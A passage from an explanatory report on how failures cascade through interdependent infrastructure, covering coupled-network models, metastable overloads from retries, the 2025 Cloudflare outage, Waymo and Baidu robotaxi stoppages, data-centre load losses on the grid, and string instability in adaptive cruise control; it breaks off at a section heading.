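| 2 | 51% | 40% |
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 4 | 47% | 31% |
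| 5 | 47% | 27% |
| 6 | 46% | 24% |
| 7 | 46% | 19% |
| 8 | 46% | 10% |
| 9 | 46% | 0% |

Increasing the initial damage by seven percentage points reduces the share of nodes that survive from 46 per cent to zero. In the worse case, the losses shrink until the fifth round and then grow again, so an observer halfway through could easily think the cascade was ending. Buldyrev and colleagues show that the number of rounds rises as the initial damage approaches the threshold for total collapse from either side.

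The collapse is abrupt because a small core cannot survive in two networks at once. Let *P* be the share of nodes that still work after the cascade ends. In a single network, *P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*)), where the bracketed term is the chance that a node has at least one link to the surviving core. In the coupled pair, a node needs such a link in both networks, so *P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))².

When *P* is small, the part in brackets is roughly *kP*. For a single network, the equation becomes *P* ≈ *pkP*, and a tiny core is possible as soon as *pk* passes 1. The core therefore shrinks gradually to nothing as the damage increases. For the pair, the right-hand side becomes about *pk*²*P*², which is much less than *P* when *P* is small. A tiny core would keep losing nodes, so the only stable outcomes are a large core or no core. At the threshold, the surviving share jumps from about 1.26/*k* (31 per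 cent for *k* = 4) to zero.

The threshold is this sharp only in infinitely large networks. In a finite network, chance decides the outcome within a band around the threshold, and quadrupling the number of nodes only halves the band's width. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that, for a given average number of links, hubs (nodes with very many links) make a single network more resistant to random failures but a coupled pair less resistant. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it fails when that node does.

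### Why a network map is a poor guide to a power grid

The model's assumptions are harsh. A telephone exchange with eight hours of battery power keeps running when its power station fails, but the model assumes that it fails immediately. The model also counts everything outside the giant component as failed, although a cut-off part of a grid may keep supplying its customers if it contains enough generation.

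When a substation fails, the power that flowed through it moves to other routes according to the laws of circuits, and it may overload lines that are nowhere near the fault. The model also leaves this out, because its failures spread along a map. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, measured how much this matters using computer models of 40 areas of the eastern North American grid. They removed up to ten nodes at a time and calculated the connectivity loss for each case, meaning the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. They then ran a simulation that recalculated the power flows, disconnected overloaded lines and balanced supply with demand in each isolated part.

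Connectivity loss predicted the size of the simulated blackouts poorly. The correlation across all cases was 0.48, so connectivity loss accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation in blackout size. For random failures, the correlation was 0.21, which accounted for about 4 per cent. Many disturbances that cut connectivity by less than 10 per cent caused very large blackouts.

The choice of model also changed which substations seemed most important. Removing the ten busiest nodes caused an average blackout of 72 per cent, against 20 per cent for ten random nodes and 5 per cent for the ten least busy. Wang and Rong (2009) had argued in a topological study that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate damage, and the study had drawn attention from government and the press. A utility that acted on it might have protected the wrong substations.

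Hines and colleagues compared one model with another rather than with real blackouts. Their simulation uses a linear approximation that leaves out voltage changes, so it couldn't have reproduced the Iberian blackout either. But records of real outages support their main point. In Dobson and colleagues' 14 years of data, the next outage was on the same line in 23 per cent of cases and on a neighbouring line in 17 per cent. In the other 60 per cent it was further away, and half of all steps in the cascades covered more than 100 miles of line. A model in which failures spread only to neighbours would miss most of these steps. Hines and colleagues studied single grids, but their objection also applies to the coupled pair, because Buldyrev and colleagues use the same kind of connectivity to decide which nodes work.

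### When coupling reduces risk

In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, coupling can only do harm, because the links between the two networks only pass on failures. Real links usually exist because they are useful. A line to a neighbouring grid can bring in power during a shortage, and a grid operator can telephone a power station to have it reduce its output before a line overloads.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) analyses links that let one network pass excess load to another, such as those between neighbouring power grids. Adding a few links makes a network's own largest cascades less likely, because its neighbour can absorb some of the excess. Beyond a certain number, more links make the largest cascades more frequent again, because neighbours pass on their own excess more easily and each new link adds to the system's load as well as its capacity.

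However, that number is safest only for the individual network. Adding links makes cascades larger across the connected networks as a whole, so an operator that reduces its own risk may increase the risk to the system as a whole. Networks with more total capacity also cause larger cascades in those with less, which could lead operators to compete to build capacity. These results come from synthetic networks that only approximate real grids, so the existence of a best level of coupling is more credible than any particular figure for it.

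In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) re-examined a power grid coupled to a communication network, using a more accurate model of how cascades develop in power systems. The grid alone was much more vulnerable in this model than in a simple one where failures spread by contact. Yet coupling it to the communication network could reduce the risk of cascades, contrary to what simpler interdependent models had suggested.

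Much of the disagreement is about what a power station does when it loses contact with its control system. According to *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, coupling makes the grid more robust if the station keeps running after its control node fails, and less robust if the station fails too. When the station keeps running, its operators lose some control but are no worse off than if the link had never existed. The number of connections between two infrastructures is therefore a poor measure of risk unless one also knows what each side does when a connection is lost.

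### Overloads that outlast their cause

In the AWS outage, a metastable failure kept EC2's management program overloaded after the database had recovered. Bronson and colleagues described this pattern in general terms in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), drawing on years of experience running large systems.

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and its clients send 700 new ones. A client that gets no answer in time tries again, up to twice. Assume also that an overloaded server answers nothing in time, because it works through a long queue and the clients have given up by the time it reaches their requests. The failure then develops as follows:

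1. In normal conditions the load of 700 is below the capacity of 1,000. The server answers every request at the first attempt, and nobody retries.
2. Another program on the same machine briefly cuts the capacity to 600. The queue grows by 100 requests a second until every request times out.
3. Clients now send each request three times, and the load rises to 2,100 a second.
4. The other program stops and the capacity returns to 1,000. The load is still 2,100, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying.

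The same 700 requests a second can therefore leave the server healthy or useless, depending on what happened earlier. It recovers unaided only if new requests fall below about 333 a second, so that three times their number is less than 1,000. Cutting them to 400 would not be enough, because the server would still receive 1,200. At 330, the server would have only 10 requests a second of spare capacity and would take nearly 17 minutes to clear a queue of 10,000. At 300, it would take less than two minutes.

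Huang, Magnusson and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022). A system cannot suffer a metastable failure if its normal load is below its normal capacity divided by the largest possible amplification. Amplification can increase the load, as retries do, or reduce the capacity. For instance, a program with a long queue may spend more of its time freeing memory (garbage collection), which leaves less time for requests. The two effects multiply. If an overload also halved the capacity of the server in the example, the safe load would fall from 333 to about 167.

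Between 333 and 1,000 requests a second, the server works well but is vulnerable, though a brief enough shock does no lasting harm. At a load of 700 requests a second, the overload persists only if retries multiply the load by more than 1,000/700, or about 1.43, before the shock ends. Otherwise the server catches up by itself.

Operators run their systems in the vulnerable range because it is much cheaper. Staying below that range, which starts at 333, would leave two thirds of the server idle. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90 per cent of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle.

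Routine measurements can encourage this. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, pointed out that adding retries lowers the daily error rate, so a team that watches only that rate will think it has improved the system. The same retries can turn a small outage into a metastable one. The daily error rate reveals little about this risk, just as ordinary days reveal little about *r* in the branching model.

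### How common metastable failures are

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports, identified 21 metastable failures, and added one from inside Twitter. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. About 45 per cent had triggers that engineers introduced, such as faulty configurations and hidden bugs, and about 35 per cent involved a surge in load. Nearly half had more than one trigger, which fits Perrow's argument that serious accidents often need several small failures at once. The outages most commonly lasted between 4 and 10 hours, though one at IBM lasted more than three days.

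The survey shows that the pattern occurs in many organisations, but it can't reliably show how often. Companies mainly publish reports on their worst failures, and the researchers had to judge from often vague descriptions. They marked several cases as only plausible.

One of their examples also supports the formula. A database cluster was running at 10 to 30 per cent of its capacity when a large surge hit it, and it recovered by itself once the surge ended. In the Twitter case, by contrast, engineers ran a peak-load test on an already busy day, and garbage collection took up more and more of the service's time. Removing enough load stopped the success rate from falling further, but the rate stayed below target for many minutes, until the service restarted.

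Loads within the formula's limit are guaranteed to be safe, but a higher load won't necessarily cause trouble. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds and retry up to five times, so the guaranteed safe load is 10/6, or about 1.7 requests a second. The researchers raised the load to 15 for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. The server stayed overloaded for the remaining half-hour of the simulation when its queue could hold 150 requests, but recovered when the queue could hold only 35.

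The difference comes from how long requests wait. A request at the back of a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, by which time the client has long since given up, while one at the back of a queue of 35 waits 3.5 seconds and gets its answer in time. The assumption that an overloaded server answers nothing in time is therefore reasonable only for the longer queue. The extra places in that queue just hold requests that clients have abandoned, so they don't loosen the coupling as a bigger buffer should in Perrow's terms.

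Researchers are still working out how to identify vulnerable systems in advance. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which queue sizes, request rates and retry policies make a metastable failure possible, while Haeberlen, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose a simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable failure states. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) criticises definitions based on overload, because overload is a symptom. It instead explains these failures by the structure of the system, in which components could help one another stabilise but act in an order that keeps interrupting the recovery. On this view, adding capacity may hide the fault without removing it.

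Isaacs and colleagues consider prediction an open problem. They can test thousands of settings with little computation in a simplified mathematical model, check the most worrying ones in simulation, and then try a few on real machines. The results do not match perfectly across these stages. After the surge, retries made up a 20 per cent higher share of requests on cloud machines running a stand-in for the service than in the simulation. By 2025, they had simulated at most three interdependent services together.

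## Where does AI sit in infrastructure, and how have failures passed through it?

AI in infrastructure ranges from software that only gives advice to software that acts without anyone checking each decision. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four arrangements by how much authority people keep. People may set only the goals and limits, approve each important action in advance, watch and override when necessary, or take no routine part. The difference between approving and overriding matters especially when people are slow to respond, because a system that needs approval stops until somebody answers, while one that people only watch carries on.

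| Authority | What the AI does | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Predicts congestion and recommends changes, which controllers consider | US air traffic (SMART) | In use |
| Acts, with people available | Drives a car, and sometimes waits for a remote worker's confirmation | Roads (Waymo) | In use |
| Acts alone | Scores every web request, and website owners' rules can block a request on that score | Networks (Cloudflare) | In use |
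| Acts alone | Balances electrical load within milliseconds | Power grids | Proposed |

In closed-loop control, a system measures, acts and measures again without waiting for a person. The best-documented AI examples are on roads and in web networks, where operators have published detailed accounts after failures. Power grids have used closed-loop control for decades, but the protection devices that disconnected Spanish power plants in 2025 work with fixed limits and need no AI. Sharma and Pursiainen suggest fully automatic AI for balancing load and stopping electrical cascades, where people are too slow, provided other safeguards keep it safe. But the current energy uses they describe are more modest, such as drones and robots that inspect transmission towers, pipelines and wind farms.

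It is harder to tell how much control AI has in finance. Sharma and Pursiainen focus on AI in physical machines, so their banking examples are mostly robots that guard branches under human supervision. Trading programs have long placed orders without a person approving each one, but many follow fixed rules, so automatic trading alone is not evidence that AI is in control.

When a system that contains AI fails, the AI's output may have been wrong, or the fault may lie in its surroundings, such as the data it receives or the people who must respond to its output. Training the AI better could help only in the first case.

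### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that stands between websites and their visitors. A program called the core proxy receives each visitor's request, applies the website owner's security settings and passes the request on. One part of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a person rather than a bot. Website owners can block requests with low scores.

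The model works from a list of features, which are traits of a request that help it tell bots from people. A database query rebuilds the list every five minutes, and Cloudflare quickly sends the resulting file to every machine in its network because the people behind bots keep changing their tactics. In its account of the outage, Cloudflare (2025) described four steps, with times in UTC:

1. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions on the database. Users could already read certain underlying tables, and the change let them see the descriptions of those tables too.
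2. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying which database it meant. It now returned the columns of the underlying tables as well, so the file contained duplicates.
3. The file doubled in size and exceeded the proxy's limit of 200 features. Engineers had set the limit because the proxy reserves memory for the features in advance, which makes it faster.
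4. The proxy's code did not handle the resulting error and crashed. Visitors got an error page instead of the website.

The first customers saw errors at 11:28. The published numbers do not quite fit together. Cloudflare said that the model used only about 60 features, and doubling that gives 120, which would not have exceeded the limit. Either the number of entries more than tripled or the file already held more features than the model used. The discrepancy does not affect the main explanation, but it matters to engineers deciding how much headroom to leave when they set such a limit.

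Cloudflare's network then recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Engineers were updating the database cluster in stages, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part, so every five minutes the whole network could receive either a good file or a bad one. If half the cluster had the update and each query ran on a random part, the chance of three bad files in a row would be one in eight, so the team would usually see at least one recovery within 15 minutes. Gradual updates normally limit the damage from a mistake, but here they also made the mistake harder to recognise. Once every part of the cluster had the update, all the files were bad and the network stayed down.

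The recoveries led the team to suspect an attack. Large distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines, had been frequent in the preceding weeks. Cloudflare's status page also went down, although another company hosted it and it did not depend on Cloudflare's network. Some engineers took this coincidence as a sign that somebody was attacking both. Others were investigating Workers KV, a data storage service that had shown the first symptoms, but only because the proxy was failing.

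By 13:37 the team was confident that the feature file was responsible. Engineers stopped production of new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had sent out an older, good file and restored most traffic. As in the AWS outage a month earlier, recovery caused another overload. Many people who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's control panel tried again, and their retries slowed it from about 14:40 until engineers added capacity at 15:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

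Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one when both failed. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked all visitors as bots. Customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing, but those who blocked bots also turned away real people. At 13:05 engineers switched Workers KV and a login service to the old version, and errors fell.

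The old proxy was the better fallback for these services, but it would not be for every website. A proxy that is running and producing scores looks healthy, so an owner who blocks bots might learn of the problem only when customers complain, whereas an error page is an obvious failure.

ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, observed the same outage from outside. Its measurements showed servers failing to process requests rather than lost network connections. These measurements independently confirm the symptoms, but ThousandEyes relied on Cloudflare's own review for the root cause.

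The model's predictions did not cause the failure, and a perfectly accurate model would have failed in the same way. The new proxy crashed before the model could score anything, and the old one output zeros because it had failed to generate scores. Machine learning contributed indirectly, because a detector that must keep up with opponents needs fresh data across the network within minutes, which leaves little time to try each file on a few machines first. An ordinary list of blocked addresses, updated just as quickly, would carry much the same risk. Most of Cloudflare's planned repairs would suit either system. The company said it would check its own files as strictly as files from users, add switches to turn features off across the network, and review how each part of the proxy handles errors.

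### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo operates driverless taxis. When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote worker, who can advise the car but does not drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns crossing. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation that it should go, and waits for the answer.

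A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The utility said the main outage began at 1:09 pm, and it peaked about two hours later at some 130,000 customers, as Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which helps regulate robotaxis, Waymo (2026) said that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, however, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed, so some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and announced the suspension a little after 7 pm, according to Mission Local (2025), which also described groups of up to five cars stalled together.

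An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer two requests a minute, and 60 requests arrive every minute. The workers clear 40, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Ten more workers would stop the queue from growing but would not shorten it. If requests instead fell to 30 a minute with the original 20 workers, the backlog would take an hour to clear.

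The example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a waiting car does not reach new intersections. In a fleet of 900 cars that sends 60 requests a minute when all are moving, the queue would level off at 300 waiting cars, because the other 600 would send only 40 a minute. Each request would then wait about seven and a half minutes. This limit makes the overload less persistent than one driven by retries, but it depends on a third of the fleet being stopped in the road, where those cars may block others and cause further requests.

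Nobody outside Waymo can do this calculation with real numbers. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it had per car or how long the stopped cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo disclosed that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA counted at least 63 retrievals. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure refers to stops, which averaged nearly two per car.

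Not all the stops happened at dark signals, because Waymo's total includes stops caused by congestion and by other drivers. Waymo said in an earlier statement, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three quarters of those crossings would not have involved a long stop. The failure had large effects on the streets even though most crossings went well.

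### How the stopped cars affected emergency services

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. At the substation where the blackout began, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews. In seven of the incidents, stopped cars blocked city transit vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

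Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the city said that dispatchers spent most of the total time on hold. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The same overload therefore stopped the cars and slowed the hotline that firefighters needed to get them moved. This happened while the blackout had raised the number of emergency calls by about 40 per cent.

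The trouble continued after Waymo stopped offering rides, and the city received most reports after that point, between 6 and 8 pm. A probable reason is that the cars still had to find somewhere to park or cross more dark intersections on the way to their depots. People may also have been reporting cars that had stopped earlier.

The city's figures could be too high because, as the city acknowledged, its records could not cleanly separate the effects of stopped cars from those of the blackout itself. They could also be too low, since staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork and transit controllers verbally reported more incidents than the records show.

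### Was Waymo's software at fault?

According to Axios, several specialists first suspected that the blackout had cut mobile phone service and left cars unable to contact remote staff. Waymo later said that staff had received too many requests. Either fault would leave a car stopped and waiting, so the two look identical from the street. Both could have occurred together, and a phone network might also fail several hours into a blackout as its batteries run down. Waymo's explanation is more specific, but outsiders would need its logs to rule out lost connections.

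Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies the safety of driverless vehicles, called the disruption an "operational management failure" in The Independent's *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He did not think the cars' software had failed, and said Waymo should have suspended service sooner. The 7,000 crossings support his view of the software. Waymo had designed its confirmation procedure when it had fewer cars, and the procedure had worked in smaller outages. It relied in effect on cars needing confirmation at different times, but the blackout made many need it at once.

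Yet the software played some part in the problem, because its estimate of uncertainty determined when a car requested help. Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. If that information lets cars cross safely without confirmation, some of the December requests were unnecessary. The software may have assessed the intersections well but used criteria for requesting help that were poorly suited to a blackout. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals.

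In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called instead for rules requiring backup remote operations. More staff would certainly have shortened the queue, but a backup centre large enough for a citywide blackout would be mostly idle on ordinary days. It is therefore cheaper to reduce the number of requests, provided the cars can operate safely without confirmation.

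After the blackout, California's two regulators, the Public Utilities Commission and the Department of Motor Vehicles, said they were looking into it. The commission's staff later asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and on 14 August 2026 they approved its expansion to more of California (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, that stopped cars might block its buses and trolleys. Staff replied that the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for road safety and that broader policy should be handled in an open rulemaking. They had considered only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements, so the approval does not settle what caused the December stops or whether they could happen again.

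### Robotaxi stoppages in 2026

The closest parallel was in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. More than 100 robotaxis operated by Baidu, a Chinese internet company, stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cited local media reports that some had stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

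The cause is still uncertain. A customer service worker told one passenger that it was a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), stated without citing evidence that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud systems, which triggered a safety rule to stop where they were. Baidu restored service in some outlying districts in August, but by early September it had not published the cause or described its repairs.

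If the commentary is right, Wuhan was a common-mode failure rather than a queue for remote help. All the cars would have lost the same connection at about the same time, so hiring more remote workers would not have helped, but software that let a car reach the roadside without the connection might have. If a faulty update or an error in the driving software stopped the cars, neither remedy would be enough. The cause matters in practice because Chinese authorities suspended new permits for driverless vehicles after the incident, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, and other companies cannot readily check their own systems for a fault that nobody has described.

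Stopping is a sensible fallback for a single self-driving car on a quiet street. It is less safe in the middle lane of a ring road, and a hundred stopped cars can obstruct a city even if each one is in a fairly safe place. A developer who tests cars one at a time could confirm that each stops correctly but miss the obstruction they cause together.

A smaller stoppage occurred in San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some stood still for so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove several, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). If a delay lasts long enough to drain a car's battery, the car remains an obstruction even after the road clears and a remote worker answers.

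On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco again after cars stopped and blocked flooded streets. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that the company had already recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May because one had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. Making cars more cautious can make them less likely to drive into floodwater but more likely to stop and block traffic, although Waymo has not said that this is what happened.

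The San Antonio case looks like a fault in the car's own AI, and so do some of Waymo's other problems that autumn. Two days after the San Francisco pause, the company issued another recall over how its cars handled closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one car had tried to drive past a police vehicle that was weaving across a freeway to hold back traffic. A shortage of remote workers or a loss of power would not explain that. The AI in these cars can apparently fail on its own, and not only when its surroundings fail, as they did in the blackout.

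### Data centres as a load on the grid

AI depends on electricity, and the data centres that run it have become large enough to disturb the grid that supplies them. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern US grid, POWER Magazine reported. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then tried several times to reconnect it, which is normal practice because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, are brief. But the arrester had failed permanently, so each attempt caused another fault, making six in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of load in Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest concentration of data centres, then disconnected from the grid almost at once.

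These customers' own equipment, not the grid, had disconnected them by switching to backup power, according to NS Energy's summary of a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. Computers are sensitive to dips in voltage, so data centres protect them with equipment that can take over the supply. In a presentation on the event, NERC (2025) described a common approach called "3 strikes you're out", in which the equipment tolerates one or two dips but switches to backup on the third, on the assumption that the supply is failing. Each data centre's equipment probably behaved as its owner intended, but the equipment at many sites counted the same dips and switched to backup at the same time.

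Voltage rose in both the Iberian blackout and the 2024 Virginia incident because the lines were carrying less power. Losing generation in Spain lowered the frequency, while losing load in Virginia raised it because the generators were producing more than customers used. The frequency in Virginia did not reach a worrying level, but NERC noted that engineers had planned the grid to survive the sudden loss of large generators, not the simultaneous loss of so much load.

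The same thing has happened at least twice more in the area, which is part of a larger grid run by the operator PJM. On 17 February 2025, about 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid. On 22 July 2026, about 3,000 MW dropped off within seconds, the largest such event PJM has experienced. *Sudden power outage at Virginia data centers* (Shafaqna, 2026) reports the local utility's explanation that a transmission line had failed and control systems in the data centres had again switched to backup. Observers detected the voltage disturbance as far away as Chicago. PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC's standard allows, and used other equipment to lower the voltage.

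PJM's quick recovery shows that the grid could absorb that loss on that day, but not that it could safely absorb a larger one, or the same one when generators were already running at their minimum and could not easily reduce their output. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that protection on the grid had cleared the original fault normally and that data centres were disconnecting too early. The Spanish government's inquiry made a similar criticism of some power plants. Data centre operators have less reason than power plant operators to notice the problem, though, because their computers keep running on backup power and their own records show that the protection worked.

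AI matters in these events mainly because it adds to the number and size of data centres. AI models did not make the decisions, and the protection responds to voltage in the same way whether the computers behind it are training a language model or storing photographs. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the formal report on the 2024 event, concerned both data centres and cryptocurrency mines. A further review, NERC (2026), described similar losses of load at mining sites.

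However, predictions from the simulations that engineers use to plan the grid were at fault. NERC examined about 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load and found that existing grid models could not predict how 77 per cent of it would behave during a disturbance. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC issued its highest level of alert in May 2026. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, replied that any guidance should reflect the technical limits of the equipment and should not single out one industry. The losses at cryptocurrency mines support its objection to singling out one industry, since a rule limited to data centres would miss some of the loads that behave in the same way. Patel's (2026) *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposed requirements to federal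 regulators in November.

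## Why can automated controllers that each work well misbehave together?

A controller measures something, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Controllers that work well alone can cause trouble together in at least three ways. A line of them can amplify a small disturbance, many of them can respond to the same signal at once, and their actions can change the measurements they receive next. All three problems can occur without machine learning. Some of the clearest measurements of amplification come from ordinary cars of the 2018 model year.

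### Amplification along a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a speed the driver chooses and slows it to maintain a gap behind a slower car. A single car is stable if it returns to a steady speed and gap after a disturbance. A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance at the front shrinks on its way to the back. A line of individually stable cars can fail to be string stable, because each car may settle after a disturbance but brake slightly harder than the car in front did.

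Suppose each car slows by 10 per cent more than the one ahead, and the leader's speed dips by 5 km/h. The first follower's speed dips by 5.5 km/h, and a tester would hardly notice the difference. The tenth follower's dips by about 13 km/h and the twentieth's by about 34. If each car instead slowed by 10 per cent less than the one ahead, the tenth follower's speed would dip by less than 2 km/h.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makes, all widely available in the United States, over more than 1,200 miles of driving. In most tests, one car followed a lead car that changed speed on a fixed schedule, such as slowing from 55 mph by 6, 10, 15 or 20 mph for five seconds. The researchers could not see the manufacturers' software, so they fitted a simple mathematical rule to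 each car's recorded behaviour and analysed the rule. All seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and longest following distances.

The team then put seven identical cars behind a lead car, with ACC on and set to the shortest distance. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and each follower braked harder than the one ahead. The last car fell below 25 mph, the minimum for its ACC, which handed control back to the driver. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, or by about 23 per cent per car. The fitted rule underestimated the slowdown, since the last car in the simulation slowed only to about 33 mph.

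The fitted rule makes it possible to calculate what would have prevented this. It sets a car's acceleration to

*k*₁(*s* − *η* − *Tv*) + *k*₂Δ*v*

where *s* is the gap to the car ahead, *η* the gap at a standstill, *v* the car's own speed, *T* the time gap it tries to keep, and Δ*v* the speed of the car ahead minus its own. The numbers *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. If the sensors had no delay, a line of such cars would be string stable only if *T*(*k*₁*T* + 2*k*₂) were at least 2. The values that Gunter and colleagues published put the seven cars between about 0.3 and 0.9.

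That number would rise if the car reacted more strongly to differences in speed or kept a longer gap. At its longest setting, the model in the eight-car test kept a gap of about two seconds. To reach 2, its *k*₂ would have to nearly triple, or its gap would have to grow to about five seconds, and a gap that long would leave room for far fewer cars on the road. Sensor delay makes the problem worse. At the shortest setting, the fitted rule for this model amplifies slow swings in speed by up to 13 per cent per car without a delay, and by up to 28 per cent with the fitted delay of 0.95 seconds.

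Outsiders cannot tell from these tests whether the factory software was entirely hand-written. But a fixed rule with five numbers reproduced the amplification, so a learned controller is not needed to explain it.

The results also do not show that ACC makes traffic worse. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) warns that human drivers may amplify disturbances too, and Gunter and colleagues left the comparison with them for later work. The finding seems to apply beyond one model year, since the 2019 study cites tests from 2003 and 2014 that found similar behaviour in other cars with ACC.

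### How one car can calm a circle of traffic

The experiments in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) used 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circle 260 metres around. The circle had no junctions or obstacles, but in one run a stop-and-go wave had formed within 93 seconds. The team then took control of one car's speed, and the wave faded. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the wave came back when that car's driver took over again.

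Loop gain explains why one car could make such a difference. It is the size of a disturbance after one trip around a loop, divided by its size at the start. A disturbance dies away when the gain is below 1, but when the gain is above 1, it grows until something limits it, such as cars coming to a stop.

Suppose that each of 22 drivers on a circular road amplifies a disturbance by 2 per cent. The loop gain is 1.02 to the power of 22, or about 1.55, so a wave comes back 55 per cent larger even though no driver does anything a passenger would notice. If a controller that halves the disturbance replaces one driver, the loop gain falls to about 0.76 and the wave fades, but the gain returns to 1.55 when the driver takes over again. In real traffic, the amplification also depends on how fast the speed swings and how late each driver reacts. Still, the example shows that nobody can judge the circle's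 stability by looking at one car, because whether the wave grows depends on the product of all the drivers' reactions.

The circle experiments used specially designed algorithms, according to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A group at the University of California, Berkeley, later produced the same effect in simulation with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score.

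### The Nashville trial

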